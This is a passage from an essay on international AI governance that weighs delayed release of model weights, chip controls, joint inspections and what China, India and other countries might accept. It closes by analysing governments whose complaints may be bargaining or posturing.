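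Developers could also wait to release a model's weights until it has been independently tested and companies have run similarly capable models behind safeguards for, say, a year. Countries far behind could tolerate this delay, since a clinic in Rwanda would lose little by using last year's model. But the Chinese developer Moonshot would lose the advantage that lets it compete with OpenAI, so China could see the delay as another attempt to hold it back.

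### What would each government accept?

For China, the most promising combination is probably joint testing, limits that bind American companies equally, and a say in writing the rules. Washington could offer that say without giving up any chips. Guaranteed access to chips would matter too, but American politicians may refuse it simply because it would help China catch up. The remedies are also hard to adopt separately. Beijing has little reason to accept inspectors while it believes that Washington will use any delay to pull ahead, and Washington has little reason to relax chip controls until inspectors can check how the chips are used. Xiao favours small steps over a grand bargain for much the same reason, and Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

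India or Kenya would gain much less from a mutual slowdown because they have no companies that could take part. Steady access, cheap computing and a share in the scientific assessment would address more of their complaints, and the leaders would give up less by providing these than by slowing down. A country far behind would also have little trouble meeting rules like Belfield's, since none of its companies would be near the threshold.

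Some governments may not believe their own complaint. A government that complains to get a better price for its cooperation will stop once it is paid, as India and China might have done over the ozone fund. But paying in full teaches other governments that complaining is profitable.

A government that complains to impress other countries is harder to satisfy, because it would lose a useful argument if the leader met its demands. It will probably reject a fair offer or find a new grievance. The leader may still want to make the offer, since other countries can judge the refusal for themselves. If Washington proposed equal inspections and Beijing turned them down without a good reason, Brazil would have grounds to doubt China's complaint. That works only if Beijing could plausibly have accepted, because an offer designed to be refused would also be posturing, which Brazilian diplomats have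 seen often.
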